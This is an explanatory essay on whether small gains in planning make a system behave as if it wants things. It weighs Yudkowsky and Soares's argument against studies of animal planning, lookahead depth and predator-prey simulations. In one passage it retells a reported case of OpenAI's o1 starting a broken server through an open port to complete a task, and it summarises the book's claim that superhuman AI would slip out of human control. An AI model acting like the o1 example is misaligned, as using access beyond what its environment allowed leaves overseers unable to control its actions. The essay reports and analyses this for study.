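# How goal-directed behaviour emerges from small increases in planning ability

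## What is the claim that a little planning leads to wanting?

Goal-directed behaviour steers towards an outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. A squirrel shows it when it finds a new way onto a bird feeder after the owner has moved the pole, and so does a chess program that wins however its opponent plays. Psychologists have studied such behaviour in animals for about a century, and philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have their own accounts of what it requires. Planning is central to many of these accounts. It means working out where various actions would lead and choosing among them on that basis.

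Adult humans make elaborate plans, but it is not obvious how the ability to plan begins, in an evolving animal or in a neural network during training, or how its weak early forms affect behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, have a definite answer. The institute works on the dangers of advanced AI, and in 2025 the two published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, threatening human survival. Part of their case is that such systems would persistently pursue objectives, including some that nobody meant to give them.

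*The Road to Wanting*, an essay in the book's online companion, explains where persistence comes from. It argues that small amounts of imagination and planning are useful long before human-level thought, and that as a mind gains more of both, it behaves more and more as if it wants things. Most of the examples are animals and household devices, so readers can examine the claim without taking a view on the book's forecast.

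### The parts of a planner

Suppose a hungry rat is in a maze with a single fork, where the left arm leads to food and the right arm to water. The rat's *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, such as "at the fork, go left". Anything that behaves has a policy in this sense, whether or not it considers consequences. A *habit* is an action that a situation triggers because the action was rewarded in the past, regardless of its present outcome. A rat with a habit of turning left because it found food there would turn left tomorrow even if someone had spoiled the food overnight.

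The technical literature calls habitual control "model-free". *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, which builds on work by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues, gives the usual computational version. The animal stores a value for each action, which is an estimate of the action's average reward, and tends to choose actions with higher values. Looking up a value takes almost no effort, but the values change only after the animal experiences the consequences of its choices, so it adapts slowly when the world changes.

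*Planning*, technically called "model-based" control, is search that uses a world model and an outcome evaluator. A *world model* is an internal means of predicting what would follow from an action, such as the rat's expectation that the right arm ends at water. An *outcome evaluator* scores predicted states as better or worse; in a thirsty rat, it scores water above food. *Search* means comparing several candidate actions, or sequences of actions, before choosing one. A thirsty rat that plans predicts food on the left and water on the right, scores both, and takes the arm with the higher score. Suppose the rat has only ever run the maze hungry and then arrives thirsty. If it plans, it can go right at once, even though going right has never been rewarded, whereas a rat with only the old habit goes left.

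*Lookahead depth* is the number of steps a planner predicts before it scores the result. With one fork the rat needs a depth of one; if each arm led to another fork, comparing pairs of turns would take a depth of two. What counts as a step depends on the task. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) measured depth in "gems". Participants traced a path on a phone screen through a grid, collecting every gem without crossing the same point twice. A planner of depth one heads for the nearest gem, then for the next nearest. This works on some grids but leads to a dead end on others, where the player has to plan as many as eight gems ahead. The study compared the opening moves of 65 people with those of eight artificial planners that differed only in depth. The best match was usually the planner with the smallest depth that could solve the grid,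 so people seem to save effort by looking further ahead only when the problem requires it.

In chess, planning depth is counted in moves. Eluchans and colleagues mention classical studies in which top players looked ahead between 3.6 and 5.4 moves on average, and another source that gives 13.8 for grandmasters. Even 13.8 moves is far short of a whole game, so expert planners must also stop somewhere and judge the position they have reached.

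*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) describes a scheme called plan-until-habit, in which the planner simulates the future up to a limited depth and then uses stored habitual values to estimate the value of what comes later. A rat in a long maze could picture the next two forks and rely on habit for its estimate of the rest. A single decision can therefore combine planning and habit in varying proportions, which is important for any claim about "a little" planning.

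### From a rock to a planner

Yudkowsky and Soares use *wantlike behaviour* to mean behaviour that steers towards an outcome even when circumstances change, whatever the thing does or does not feel. An object would show it if it kept changing course to avoid ravines until it reached the bottom of a mountain. A physicist may remark that a rock rolling downhill "wants" to be lower, but the rock does not show wantlike behaviour, because it does nothing to get round a ravine in its way.

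A household thermostat is one of the simplest devices that qualifies. It switches the heating on when the house falls below 70°F (about 21°C) and the air conditioning on above 74°F (about 23°C). The most basic kind contains two bonded strips of different metals, which bend as they warm because one expands more than the other. The strips trip the heater's switch at one curvature and the air conditioner's at another. The thermostat stores no number for the temperature, yet it keeps the house within a four-degree band through a wide range of weather.

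Because of this kind of steering, someone who recorded the weather and the indoor temperature all winter would find that cold days hardly affect the temperature of the house, since the heater burns more gas on those days. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to explain why biochemistry, which is full of thermostat-like loops, is so hard to untangle. It also illustrates wantlike behaviour in general fairly well, since the outcome stays nearly constant while the effort varies.

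A thermostat has only one of the parts described above, a policy. It doesn't predict what the heater will do, compare alternatives or learn from failure. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater comes on and stays on, and no part of the device detects that hours of heating haven't changed the reading. The engineer who designed it did predict what the heater would do, but that prediction isn't part of the thermostat. The paper uses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to show why a designer's goals and predictions should be kept separate from the processes inside the machine. Deep Blue's engineers wanted to beat Garry Kasparov for fame, promotion and progress in computing. The computer, not the engineers, searched through the chess moves, and it did so without any interest in fame.

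*A generative spiking neural-network model of goal-directed behaviour and one-step planning* uses the word "goal" only for an internal representation of a desired state. This excludes states that an organism merely converges to, such as a warm-blooded animal's usual body temperature. By that definition, a thermostat has no goal, even though it behaves as if it wants something.

The next example, the wasp, introduces learning from failure. Some digger wasps repeat the same inspection of the burrow each time an experimenter moves their prey, while others stop after a few rounds, as though they had noticed that the routine was not working. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that slightly less rigid reflexes might produce the same behaviour.

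Their beaver example introduces aims that can be met by many different means. They suppose that a spider builds its web by following instructions not far from "turn left here". A beaver might instead treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever works. It could picture the effect of more twigs in a particular place, adopt "add twigs here" as a subordinate goal, and pass that goal to the parts of the brain that move its limbs. If the first twigs were rotten and broke, it could expect similar-looking twigs to break too and fetch different ones. This is speculation by their own account. They say they are not experts on beavers, and they allow that some insect may manage all of this. The example illustrates what a middling planner would be like, but it is not evidence that beavers are such planners.

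A full planner combines these abilities. It updates its world model as events unfold, uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, imagines states worth reaching, and searches for strategies to reach them, from the broad approach down to the next movement. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that performance improves all the way from reflex to planner, and that this is why evolution kept producing animals that behave as though they want things.

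### The driver and the map

They explain why planning improves performance by comparing two drivers. One memorises turns, such as "sharp left at the gas station", while the other learns a street map and works out routes from it. Both can get from A to B, but the second driver can handle new journeys much sooner.

Consider, for example, a town with 20 junctions where three roads meet at each. To get from any junction to any other, the memoriser needs a route for each ordered pair of start and destination, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 routes. The map-learner needs only the road segments. Three roads at each of 20 junctions make 60 road ends, and each segment has two ends, so there are 30 segments to learn.

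The gap widens as the town grows. With 40 junctions on the same pattern there are 1,560 pairs and 60 segments, so doubling the town's size roughly quadruples what the memoriser must learn but only doubles what the map-learner must learn. The memoriser also has more to update when the town changes. If an average route in the smaller town uses three segments, the 380 routes use segments 1,140 times in all, or 38 times per segment. A single closed road therefore spoils about 38 memorised routes, while the map-learner has to cross out only one line.

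The second driver also has to search the map and needs some way to rank the results, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares speak of a world model together with a search engine that embodies an outcome evaluator. Because the evaluator is a separate part, it can change while the map stays the same. If the second driver stops caring about the shortest route and starts avoiding the toll bridge, they can replan every journey that afternoon, whereas the memoriser's old preference is built into all 380 routes.

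The comparison favours the map by assuming that the driver goes everywhere. Someone who only drives home needs to remember one turn at each of the other 19 junctions, which is less to learn than 30 segments. By this crude count, the map is less to learn once there are two destinations, which require 38 turns. The map-learner also has to work out a route on every trip. Leaving a junction by any of three roads, with two ways onward at each junction after that, gives 48 possible paths by the fifth segment, whereas the memoriser only has to recall the turn at each junction. How much planning is worth therefore depends on how varied and changeable the journeys are.

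A driver can also combine memorising and planning. Someone who knows ten of the 30 segments can already find an occasional short cut and otherwise use memorised routes. Yudkowsky and Soares need this to be true in general, because they say the shift from memorising to planning "isn't an all-or-nothing mental change".

### Three claims in one

Their conclusion takes only a few sentences, but it contains three claims, and any one of them could be false while the others hold.

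One assumption is that even weak planning is useful. A system with a shallow, inaccurate planner has to do better than a similar system with none, even after accounting for the time and energy the planner uses. Yudkowsky and Soares set a low standard, saying that planning can be useful if it is at least as good as a thermostat. But a planner can fail to meet even that standard. A driver with a wrong map, for example, may do worse than a driver with no map and a good memory for turns. Planning further ahead doesn't always help either. In the gem puzzles of Eluchans and colleagues, a planner that looked six gems ahead could fail on a grid that a planner looking five gems ahead solved, because it committed to the shortest path through six gems, which could start differently from the path the other planner took.

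Another part of the claim is that planning accumulates by small steps, each useful enough for natural selection or training to keep it. The argument from brain size is that a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's if extra flexibility had brought no benefit short of human intelligence. However, the parts of a planner look useless alone. Predictions don't help an animal that never compares actions, and comparing actions requires scoring them. If all the parts had to arrive together, weak planning might be very useful and still almost never arise. The plan-until-habit scheme that Sezener and colleagues describe suggests a way around this. An animal with habits already has stored values that can serve as something like an evaluator, so being able to predict even one step ahead could be useful immediately. Whether planning developed this way in brains or artificial networks is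 an empirical question.

The remaining claim is that the result looks like wanting. *Learning to Want*, another page of the online companion, uses "wants" to mean that an AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. The AI need not have human-style desires or feelings. AI Frontiers retells an example from the book, in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but one of the servers was not running because of a mistake by the programmers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task.

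Even in this behavioural sense, a system can plan without wanting anything. A navigation app plans routes well and recalculates after each missed turn, but it will plan equally well for any other destination the driver enters, and it does nothing to stop the driver from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore also argue that minds which accumulate planning machinery come to keep pursuing outcomes of their own.

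People dispute whether behaviour of this kind counts as wanting. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that a computer follows simple instructions and has no desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he says, that is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency, and treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". This doesn't refute the behavioural claim, because a system can steer even if its steering comes entirely from training, just as a thermostat's comes from an engineer. Fortnow's point about the book as a whole is better. He observes that its third chapter offers wants as a way of reasoning about AI, but the later chapters treat a superintelligence as though it really had preferences and acted in its own interest.

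## When does a little lookahead do better than a habit?

Habits take little effort, but they make people miss things. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* cites work on virtual mazes suggesting that after nine runs, most people overlooked half of the short cuts that opened up later. A planner would have found them, but whether checking on every run is worthwhile depends on how often short cuts appear, how much they shorten the route and how much effort checking takes.

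### The rule for limited lookahead

A planner with a lookahead depth of *d* considers the possible sequences of *d* actions and gives each one a score:

score = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(d) + V(end)

Here r(1) is the reward the world model predicts for the first step, r(2) the reward for the second, and so on. V(end) is the estimated value of the state the sequence reaches, meaning all the reward still to come from there. The planner finds the sequence with the highest score, takes its first action, and usually plans again from the resulting state. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that averages over chance outcomes and shrinks each reward a little for every step of delay.

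In the plan-until-habit scheme, the last term, V(end), is a stored habitual value. Suppose a rat at a fork can go left to a crumb worth 2 and then a dead end, or right into an empty room with cheese worth 5 beyond it. If the rat has often found cheese that way, its stored value for the room is 5, and one step of lookahead is enough because left scores 2 and right scores 5. If the cheese arrived only this morning, and the rat saw it arrive, its world model is up to date but its stored value for the room is still 0. The rat now needs two steps of lookahead to choose the cheese, because with one step it scores the right path at 0 and takes the crumb.

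Looking further ahead therefore makes up for inaccurate stored values. A planner with exactly right values would never need to look more than one step ahead, and lookahead helps most where the values are wrong but the model is right. This is also why planning fades with practice. In Sezener and colleagues' model, control shifts gradually from planning to habit, rather than all at once as in earlier theories. As the habitual values become more accurate, further planning is worth less, so an experienced agent searches less deeply than a beginner.

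Looking further ahead has two main drawbacks. The first is that there are more sequences of actions to compare. With *b* options at each of *d* steps, there are *b* to the power *d* sequences. Two options give 8 sequences over three steps and 1,024 over ten; three options give 27 and 59,049. Some algorithms avoid examining every sequence, but the number they do examine still grows quickly in most sizeable problems. The second drawback is that errors accumulate. If a world model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it predicts a whole three-step sequence correctly about 73% of the time and a ten-step sequence about 35% of the time.

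### Gaps and slopes

The effort that planning takes affects whether it can improve by small steps. In an example with invented numbers, an agent has two options at each step and loses 0.5 points for each sequence it examines. If its lookahead reaches the reward, it gets 10 points. Otherwise it falls back on habit and gets 1. Depth zero means it doesn't plan.

| Lookahead depth | Sequences | Cost | Net gain if the reward is always three steps away | Net gain if it is one, two or three steps away equally often |
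|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

When the reward is always three steps away, looking only one or two steps ahead takes effort and brings no benefit. An agent that went from depth one to depth two would be worse off, and at either depth it would do worse than an agent with no planner. An agent that improves only by small, immediately useful steps would therefore get stuck before reaching depth three.

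When the distance to the reward varies, each extra step of search depth, up to the third, improves the same planner's net score, because some of the problems are easy enough for a weak planner to solve. At depth two, it reaches the reward in two cases out of three, for an average score of 7, or 5 after subtracting 2 for the search.

Not every kind of variety removes the dip. If the reward is equally often one or three steps away, depths one, two and three net 4.5, 3.5 and 6, so depth two again does worse than depth one. The problems have to include the intermediate difficulties too. The best depth also depends on how much each searched sequence subtracts from the reward. If it subtracts 1 instead of 0.5, the three depths net 2, 3 and 2 on the evenly varied problems, so looking two steps ahead is best.

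An agent that can decide how long to think has another way to get past a step of lookahead that isn't worthwhile by itself, because, unlike natural selection, it can take later steps into account. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes work by Callaway and colleagues, who treat planning as a series of decisions in which the value of one computation depends on which computations will follow. In the first version of the example, the second step of lookahead loses 1 but leads to a third step that gains 7. An agent that judges each step separately stops too early, whereas one that considers the whole series continues to depth three.

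### A task in which planning earned nothing

Psychologists who study planning in people have relied heavily on the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues devised. The participant first chooses between two pictures. One leads to state B on 70% of trials and state C on 30%, and the other leads to B on 30% and C on 70%. In either state, the participant then chooses between two options, each of which pays out with a probability that drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

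The rare transitions show whether people choose by habit or by planning. Suppose someone picks the first picture, lands in C by the rare route and wins. Habit leads them to pick the first picture again, since that choice was rewarded. A planner switches to the second picture because it is more likely to lead back to C, where they won. Most groups of participants show a mixture of the two.

In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated agents whose strategies ranged from pure habit to pure planning, with mixtures in between. Planning made practically no difference to earnings at any combination of learning rate and randomness the researchers tried. Two popular variants of the task had much the same flaw of barely rewarding planning.

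They traced the problem to five features of the task. The payout probabilities of two options differed by only about one sixth on average, so choosing the better one gained little. The probabilities also drifted slowly enough for habit to track them. Rare transitions sent planners to the wrong place three times in ten. The task also included a second choice, and planning helps only with the first. Because both states offered two options, each state probably contained a fairly good one, which made the first choice matter less. Finally, a bare win or loss carries little information about how good an option is, so the planner had poor values to plan with.

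Removing any one of these features barely strengthened the link between planning and reward, but removing all five strengthened it by a factor of about 230. Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations, and even the best task with four features removed fell far short of the task with all five removed. So there can be gaps in the environment as well as in the planner. An environment may become better suited to planning in several ways before planning noticeably increases reward.

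In the redesigned task, each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other always flies to a purple one. Each planet has one alien, who gives between −4 and +5 points, and the amount changes quickly. If the red planet's alien has just given a lot of points, a planner knows at once which ship to take from either pair, while someone relying on habit has to learn about each pair separately.

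The researchers recruited 406 people online, gave each version of the task to about half of them, and analysed data from 381. In the old task, the estimated share of planning in a person's choices was not reliably correlated with their earnings (0.10). In the new one the correlation was 0.55. The fitted line for the new task rises from 0.58 points per trial for pure habit to 1.25 for pure planning, which is 2.15 times as much. The corresponding rise in the old task was under 1%. People also planned more in the new task, where planning earned more points, with a median share of 0.48 against 0.27 in the old one. Kool and colleagues allow that the reliable spaceships or the possibility of losing points may have prompted this, rather than people weighing up whether planning was worthwhile.

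In this task, the model predicts which planet a ship will reach and then uses that planet's stored value, which is the lookahead rule with a depth of one. In a suitable environment, a single step of lookahead can therefore roughly double the reward from habit. The result is less informative about mixtures with only a little planning, because a straight line fitted to the whole range gives the average gain and could hide a dip in reward at the low end.

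### Poor models favour short horizons

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent that has learned its world model from limited experience can make better decisions by planning less far ahead, even if computation is free. This gives a reason for shallow planning besides the usual one, which is that it saves effort.

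The researchers control the planning horizon with a discount factor, γ, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. By a common rule of thumb, the horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.5 means about 2 steps and 0.99 means about 100. The agent plans with one value of γ, and the researchers judge its policy by another, which reflects how much the future really matters.

Their explanation is overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample. For a given set of rewards, an agent with γ at 0 can have only one best policy, barring ties, which is to take the largest immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, many more policies could be best, depending on what the agent believes about where its actions lead. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best. An agent with little experience is then likely to choose one that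 looks good only because of chance events in that experience.

Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss, which has two parts. The first comes from ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks to zero as the planning horizon approaches the real one. The second comes from errors in the model. It grows with the planning horizon and shrinks with experience, halving each time the number of observations quadruples. The best planning horizon is usually an intermediate one, and it lengthens as the agent learns.

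They then tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems, giving the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of experience in each. The true γ was 0.99, a horizon of about a hundred steps, but the γ that worked best for planning averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. The best γ rose with the amount of experience. The random problems probably exaggerate the effect, because each action scattered the agent over five of the ten states and so had little influence on the distant future. Still, the direction of the result supports one of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims, that an animal or network with only a rough model can get most of the available benefit from a few steps of lookahead, and that deeper planning becomes worthwhile as the model improves.

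Recent neural-network planners show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that a learned world model controlled each of four simulated systems best with a planning horizon between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the standard setting of 6, and planning required 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. This planner observes the system's actual state after each action, so it never relies on its predictions for long.

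A more accurate model doesn't guarantee better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a navigation task and finds that the one with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at reaching distant goals. One possible reason is that its predictions led the planner to commit to extreme actions. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, and three versions are too few to tell which difference mattered. The result still shows that one-step accuracy is not a reliable measure of planning ability.

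### When deeper search makes worse choices

Looking further ahead can make decisions worse, even with a perfect world model. Nau (1980) proved this for a class of two-player games in *Pathology on Game Trees*. His program knew the rules exactly and searched by minimax, the standard method for such games. Minimax assumes that each player will choose the best move available, scores the positions at the edge of the search, and works backwards from these scores to the current move. In Nau's games, deeper search made the choice of move more and more random unless it reached the end of the game. This contradicted the belief, held by almost everyone at the time, that deeper search improved play. When each critical position had one good and one bad move, the chance of choosing the good one fell towards 50% as the search deepened.

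The problem was the evaluator, which sometimes misjudged positions and could give only a limited number of different scores. As the program carried these scores back through more levels, more of the available moves ended up with the same score, so it had to pick among them at random. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

Nau noted that this pathology did not seem to occur in chess or checkers, and much of the later work is an attempt to explain why. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, compared an evaluator that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree with one that recognised them at various levels. Only the first produced pathology. The invented example is similar in that all the reward was at one depth, but the mechanism is different. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found some pathological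 situations in all three games they tested: chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, report that Nau, Luštrek and colleagues concluded that the effect is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and when the evaluator gives few distinct scores. Nguyen and Ramanujan also showed that the effect can occur in a newer search method, from the family that powered the Go program AlphaGo.

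Finding a route across a map is closer to what an animal does. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko set 1,000 such problems on maps from a commercial computer game and solved each with lookahead depths from 1 to 10. In 92.8% of the problems, at least one increase in depth led to a longer route. This test was strict, since a problem counted even if only one of the nine increases lengthened the route. When they looked at single decisions in isolation, an extra step of lookahead turned a right move into a wrong one at only 3.9% of the locations on the maps.

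Most of the pathology arose because the program searched once and then followed the result for as many moves as it had looked ahead, so a deep planner made many moves on an old plan. When the program searched again before every move, the share of problems with a setback fell to about 40%. Learning also contributed, because the program corrected its distance estimates as it went, and shallow searches benefited more from these corrections. Luštrek and Bulitko also point to over-optimism. The program favoured places that seemed close to the goal, and a search that considers more places is more likely to find one whose estimate is badly wrong.

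These findings suggest that an additional step of planning doesn't always make a mind more effective. Most of the harm appears when a planner that already looks ahead looks further, and replanning often removes much of it, so the findings aren't evidence against weak planning itself.

### Choosing how far to look

A sensible agent would look far ahead only where it helps. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a chess player, who gains little from lookahead in the opening but a great deal in a complicated middle game. They used this idea in an algorithm that learns a policy by repeatedly improving its value estimates, and tested it on a maze of 30 by 30 squares. In roughly 90% of the squares, a single step of lookahead improved the estimates by much more than the theory guarantees. The algorithm could therefore search deeply only in the squares where its estimates were furthest off.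 One version looked two steps ahead in 10% of the squares, four steps in 5% and eight steps in 2%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that such mixtures needed no more computation than the best fixed depth, and sometimes much less. Looking one step ahead everywhere took little computation per round, but it needed so many rounds that it used more in total than the best fixed depth. The algorithm needs an estimate of the true values before it starts, to identify where its own estimates are poor, but a rough solution of a coarser maze was good enough. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) adapts the horizon for a different reason. Its agent learns where the errors of its world model add up fastest, so that it can plan less far ahead there.

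Looking further ahead also stops helping at some point, even when the forecast is perfect. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines an "effective planning horizon" for a battery operator who buys and sells electricity, as the length of forecast beyond which more information about the future adds no profit. A planner that looks further takes longer to reach the same decisions.

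Agents built on language models often have to decide whether to make a new plan or continue with the old one. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) proposes that an agent should replan only when the expected improvement outweighs three drawbacks: the expense of generating text, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often, which is worse when the plans are poor. The first two shrink as models become cheaper and faster. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) considers what would happen if planning required no resources. In its mathematical model, an agent that always aims for the best available plan revises it at nearly every disturbance, unless the designer penalizes each change for the disruption it causes to others relying on the old plan.

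## Could natural selection have favoured weak planners?

Luck aside, a mutation that slightly improves an animal's planning will spread only if its carriers leave more offspring than other animals. Better decisions may bring more food or fewer fatal encounters, but extra brain tissue uses energy all day, and an animal that stops to think loses time. For planning to evolve gradually, the benefits must outweigh these drawbacks at every step, beginning with the first. Otherwise selection would get stuck, like the agent in the invented example whose reward was always three steps away.

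Natural selection can favour a step towards planning because it helps the animal in some other way. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (Osvath and Johansson, 2024) describes two possible cases in fish. One is a mental map, which lets a fish reach a place from a new starting point. The other is the cerebellum, which predicts how the fish's own movements will affect its senses, so that the fish can tell a rock it is swimming towards from something coming at it. Nobody knows whether fish brains combine the two. But both make predictions and are useful to an animal that never compares imagined actions, so planning may have needed fewer new parts than it seems to.

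### What brain size can show

In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that flexible behaviour gave animals an advantage long before it reached the human level, since otherwise, they reason, mice would have brains no bigger than a spider's.

The argument relies on the fact that brains use a lot of energy. According to Osvath and Johansson, mammals and birds have at least 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size and use about 20 times as much energy. Reptile species with relatively large brains tend to live shorter lives, whereas mammals and birds with relatively large brains tend to live longer. Osvath and Johansson argue that a reptile's extra neurons take energy from the upkeep of its body, while a mammal's or a bird's help to bring in more energy than they use. Other differences between species may contribute to the pattern,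 but it suggests that a larger brain can be worth the energy it uses in one kind of animal and not in another.

So larger brains probably did benefit the ancestors of mice, long before there were humans, but the benefit need not have come from planning. MacIver and Finlay, in *The neuroecology of the water-to-land transition*, give several other reasons why land animals might need more neurons. The land holds about a hundred times the living mass of the sea, so an animal there has more things to judge as good or bad. With a neck and mobile eyes, it can inspect about a million times the volume of space that a fish can. It also has to coordinate several jointed limbs on sand, mud and tree trunks, whereas a fish mainly has to aim its mouth. MacIver and Finlay think planning mattered too, but we can't use brain size to separate its contribution from those of perception, memory and movement.

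Animals can behave flexibly without planning. In *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution*, Bennett (2021) explains that the tiny worm *C. elegans* will cross a strip of copper, which it dislikes, to reach food if the food smells strong enough relative to the concentration of copper. Carbon dioxide, which can signal either food or predators, attracts the worm when it is hungry and repels it when it is well fed. Chemical signals of hunger act directly on the worm's sensory neurons, so its preferences can change without the worm predicting what eating would be like.

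The argument from brain size therefore counts against the view that only human-level intelligence is advantageous, but it provides little evidence about planning in particular. A better test would change only how far ahead an animal looks, which is possible in a simulation.

### A chase on a grid

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal on a 15-by-15 grid. The prey started in the middle of one edge and had to reach a safe square in the middle of the opposite edge, at least fourteen moves away. A predator started at a random place and was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It headed for the prey three quarters of the time and moved randomly otherwise. A run ended when the prey reached safety, when the predator caught it, or after 200 steps.

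Some of the prey planned by using Monte Carlo tree search before every move to simulate their own moves and the predator's replies. When a simulated chase went beyond the part of the tree already explored, they continued it with random moves to estimate roughly how it would end. If the predator was out of sight, the prey considered various places where it might be.

The researchers set the planner's strength by limiting how many states it could simulate before each move, mainly to 100, 1,000 or 5,000. With four directions at each step, there are 4,096 sequences of six moves, so even the strongest planner could simulate only about six moves ahead. By the same count, 100 states cover about three moves and 1,000 cover nearly five.

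The other prey acted from habit. They had a library of routes and were more likely to repeat a route that had led to safety. Once they chose a route, they followed it to the end, whatever the predator did.

In the first experiment the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Seeing farther made no significant difference to the survival of the 100-state planner, but it clearly helped the 1,000-state and 5,000-state planners. An earlier version of the work, *How sensory ecology affects the utility of planning* (Mugan and MacIver, 2018), found that prey with no planning had a survival rate of zero however far they could see, and that more planning helped short-sighted prey only slightly. Prey with no planning simulate a single state and so move more or less at random, which means their zero survival rate shows only that planning is better than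 having no sensible policy.

A short-sighted animal with a weak planner gained little from improving only its sight or only its planning. If each improvement also took energy, selection might have favoured neither, even though the two together would have brought a net benefit. Selection could still have favoured better planning if sight had first improved for some other reason.

In the empty grid, prey that relied on habit did about as well as the 5,000-state planner at every visual range. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the walls, away from the predator, so a memorised route was as good as a new plan. Northwestern University's *Hunting in savanna-like landscapes may have poured jet fuel on brain evolution* (2020) describes survival in the simple environments as low for both kinds of prey.

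The second experiment let the prey see any distance but added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. Mugan and MacIver generated 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter, from an empty grid to a highly cluttered one. Planners survived most often at intermediate levels of clutter, where additional planning also helped them most. They hid behind obstacles, and sometimes lured the predator round one side before escaping round the other. Which tactic worked depended on where the predator was, so routes that had worked before were unreliable, and habit did much worse than planning. In very cluttered grids only one or two routes were left, and habit again did about as well as planning.

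The planners' advantage here also depended on seeing far ahead. In the 30 layouts where successful routes varied most, the researchers limited the planners' sight to one, three or five squares. Their survival fell and was no longer significantly different from that of habit-driven prey with unlimited sight.

Even in these layouts, the prey didn't have to plan all the time. In *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (2019), Mugan and MacIver tested prey that followed habit in enclosed areas and switched to planning just before entering well-connected, exposed ones. These prey used habit 75% to 85% of the time, yet their survival rate was only 9% lower than that of prey that always planned, a difference that was not statistically significant. An animal that plans only at such moments uses far fewer resources for planning, which makes the requirement for gradual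 evolution easier to meet.

### How much the chase proves

The results support the idea that incomplete planning can be useful, since a planner that saw less than half the way to safety still outperformed habit in the right surroundings. But the simulated prey did not evolve. Each animal had a fixed method of choosing and passed nothing on to offspring. The experiments also measured only one benefit of planning, whereas selection would act on its disadvantages too.

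Planning used no energy in the simulations, and it took no time because the predator waited for the prey to finish. Running the simulations on the cluttered grids alone took about 300,000 hours of processing. In their supplement, Mugan and MacIver say that the planning algorithm is "not biologically feasible", and they treat its performance as an upper limit on what an animal could achieve by methods that need less computation. *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022) describes a first attempt to use the same kind of search for an agent that had to evade a predator as well as a mouse does, and the amount of computation was again an obstacle.

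The prey also had a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. Real animals have to learn both, and Jiang and colleagues showed that a rough model makes long plans less reliable. Giving the prey this knowledge probably exaggerates the advantage of the strongest planner. It may matter less for a weak planner, which relies on fewer predictions in a row.

The treatment of habit is harder to assess, because it helped the habit-driven prey in one way and handicapped them in another. Mugan and MacIver copied the habits from the 5,000-state planner's successes so that the two kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge. This spared the habit-driven prey from learning by trial and error, which can be fatal in nature. But these prey also ignored a predator in plain view. A less rigid habit, such as turning away from the predator whenever it appears, involves no planning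 and might have done better among the obstacles. The result at middling clutter therefore shows that planning beat fixed routes, but not necessarily that it would beat every policy without planning.

The published comparison of planning with habit also used the strongest planner. The study didn't compare a good set of habits with the same habits plus two or three moves of lookahead, which is the important comparison for the claim that planning could have started small.

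### Agents that learn or evolve

In *The Introspective Agent*, Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022) trained their animals instead of supplying them with a planner. A predator and its prey, each controlled by a neural network, learned by trial and error in a round arena with three obstacles. The researchers varied the predator's speed, field of view and "planning ability", their term for the discount factor, γ, used in training. They set γ to 0.90, 0.93 or 0.99, which by the usual rule of thumb correspond to horizons of about 10, 14 and 100 steps.

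The table gives the number of prey that a predator of average speed caught in 10,000 steps.

| Field of view | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.93 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 74 |
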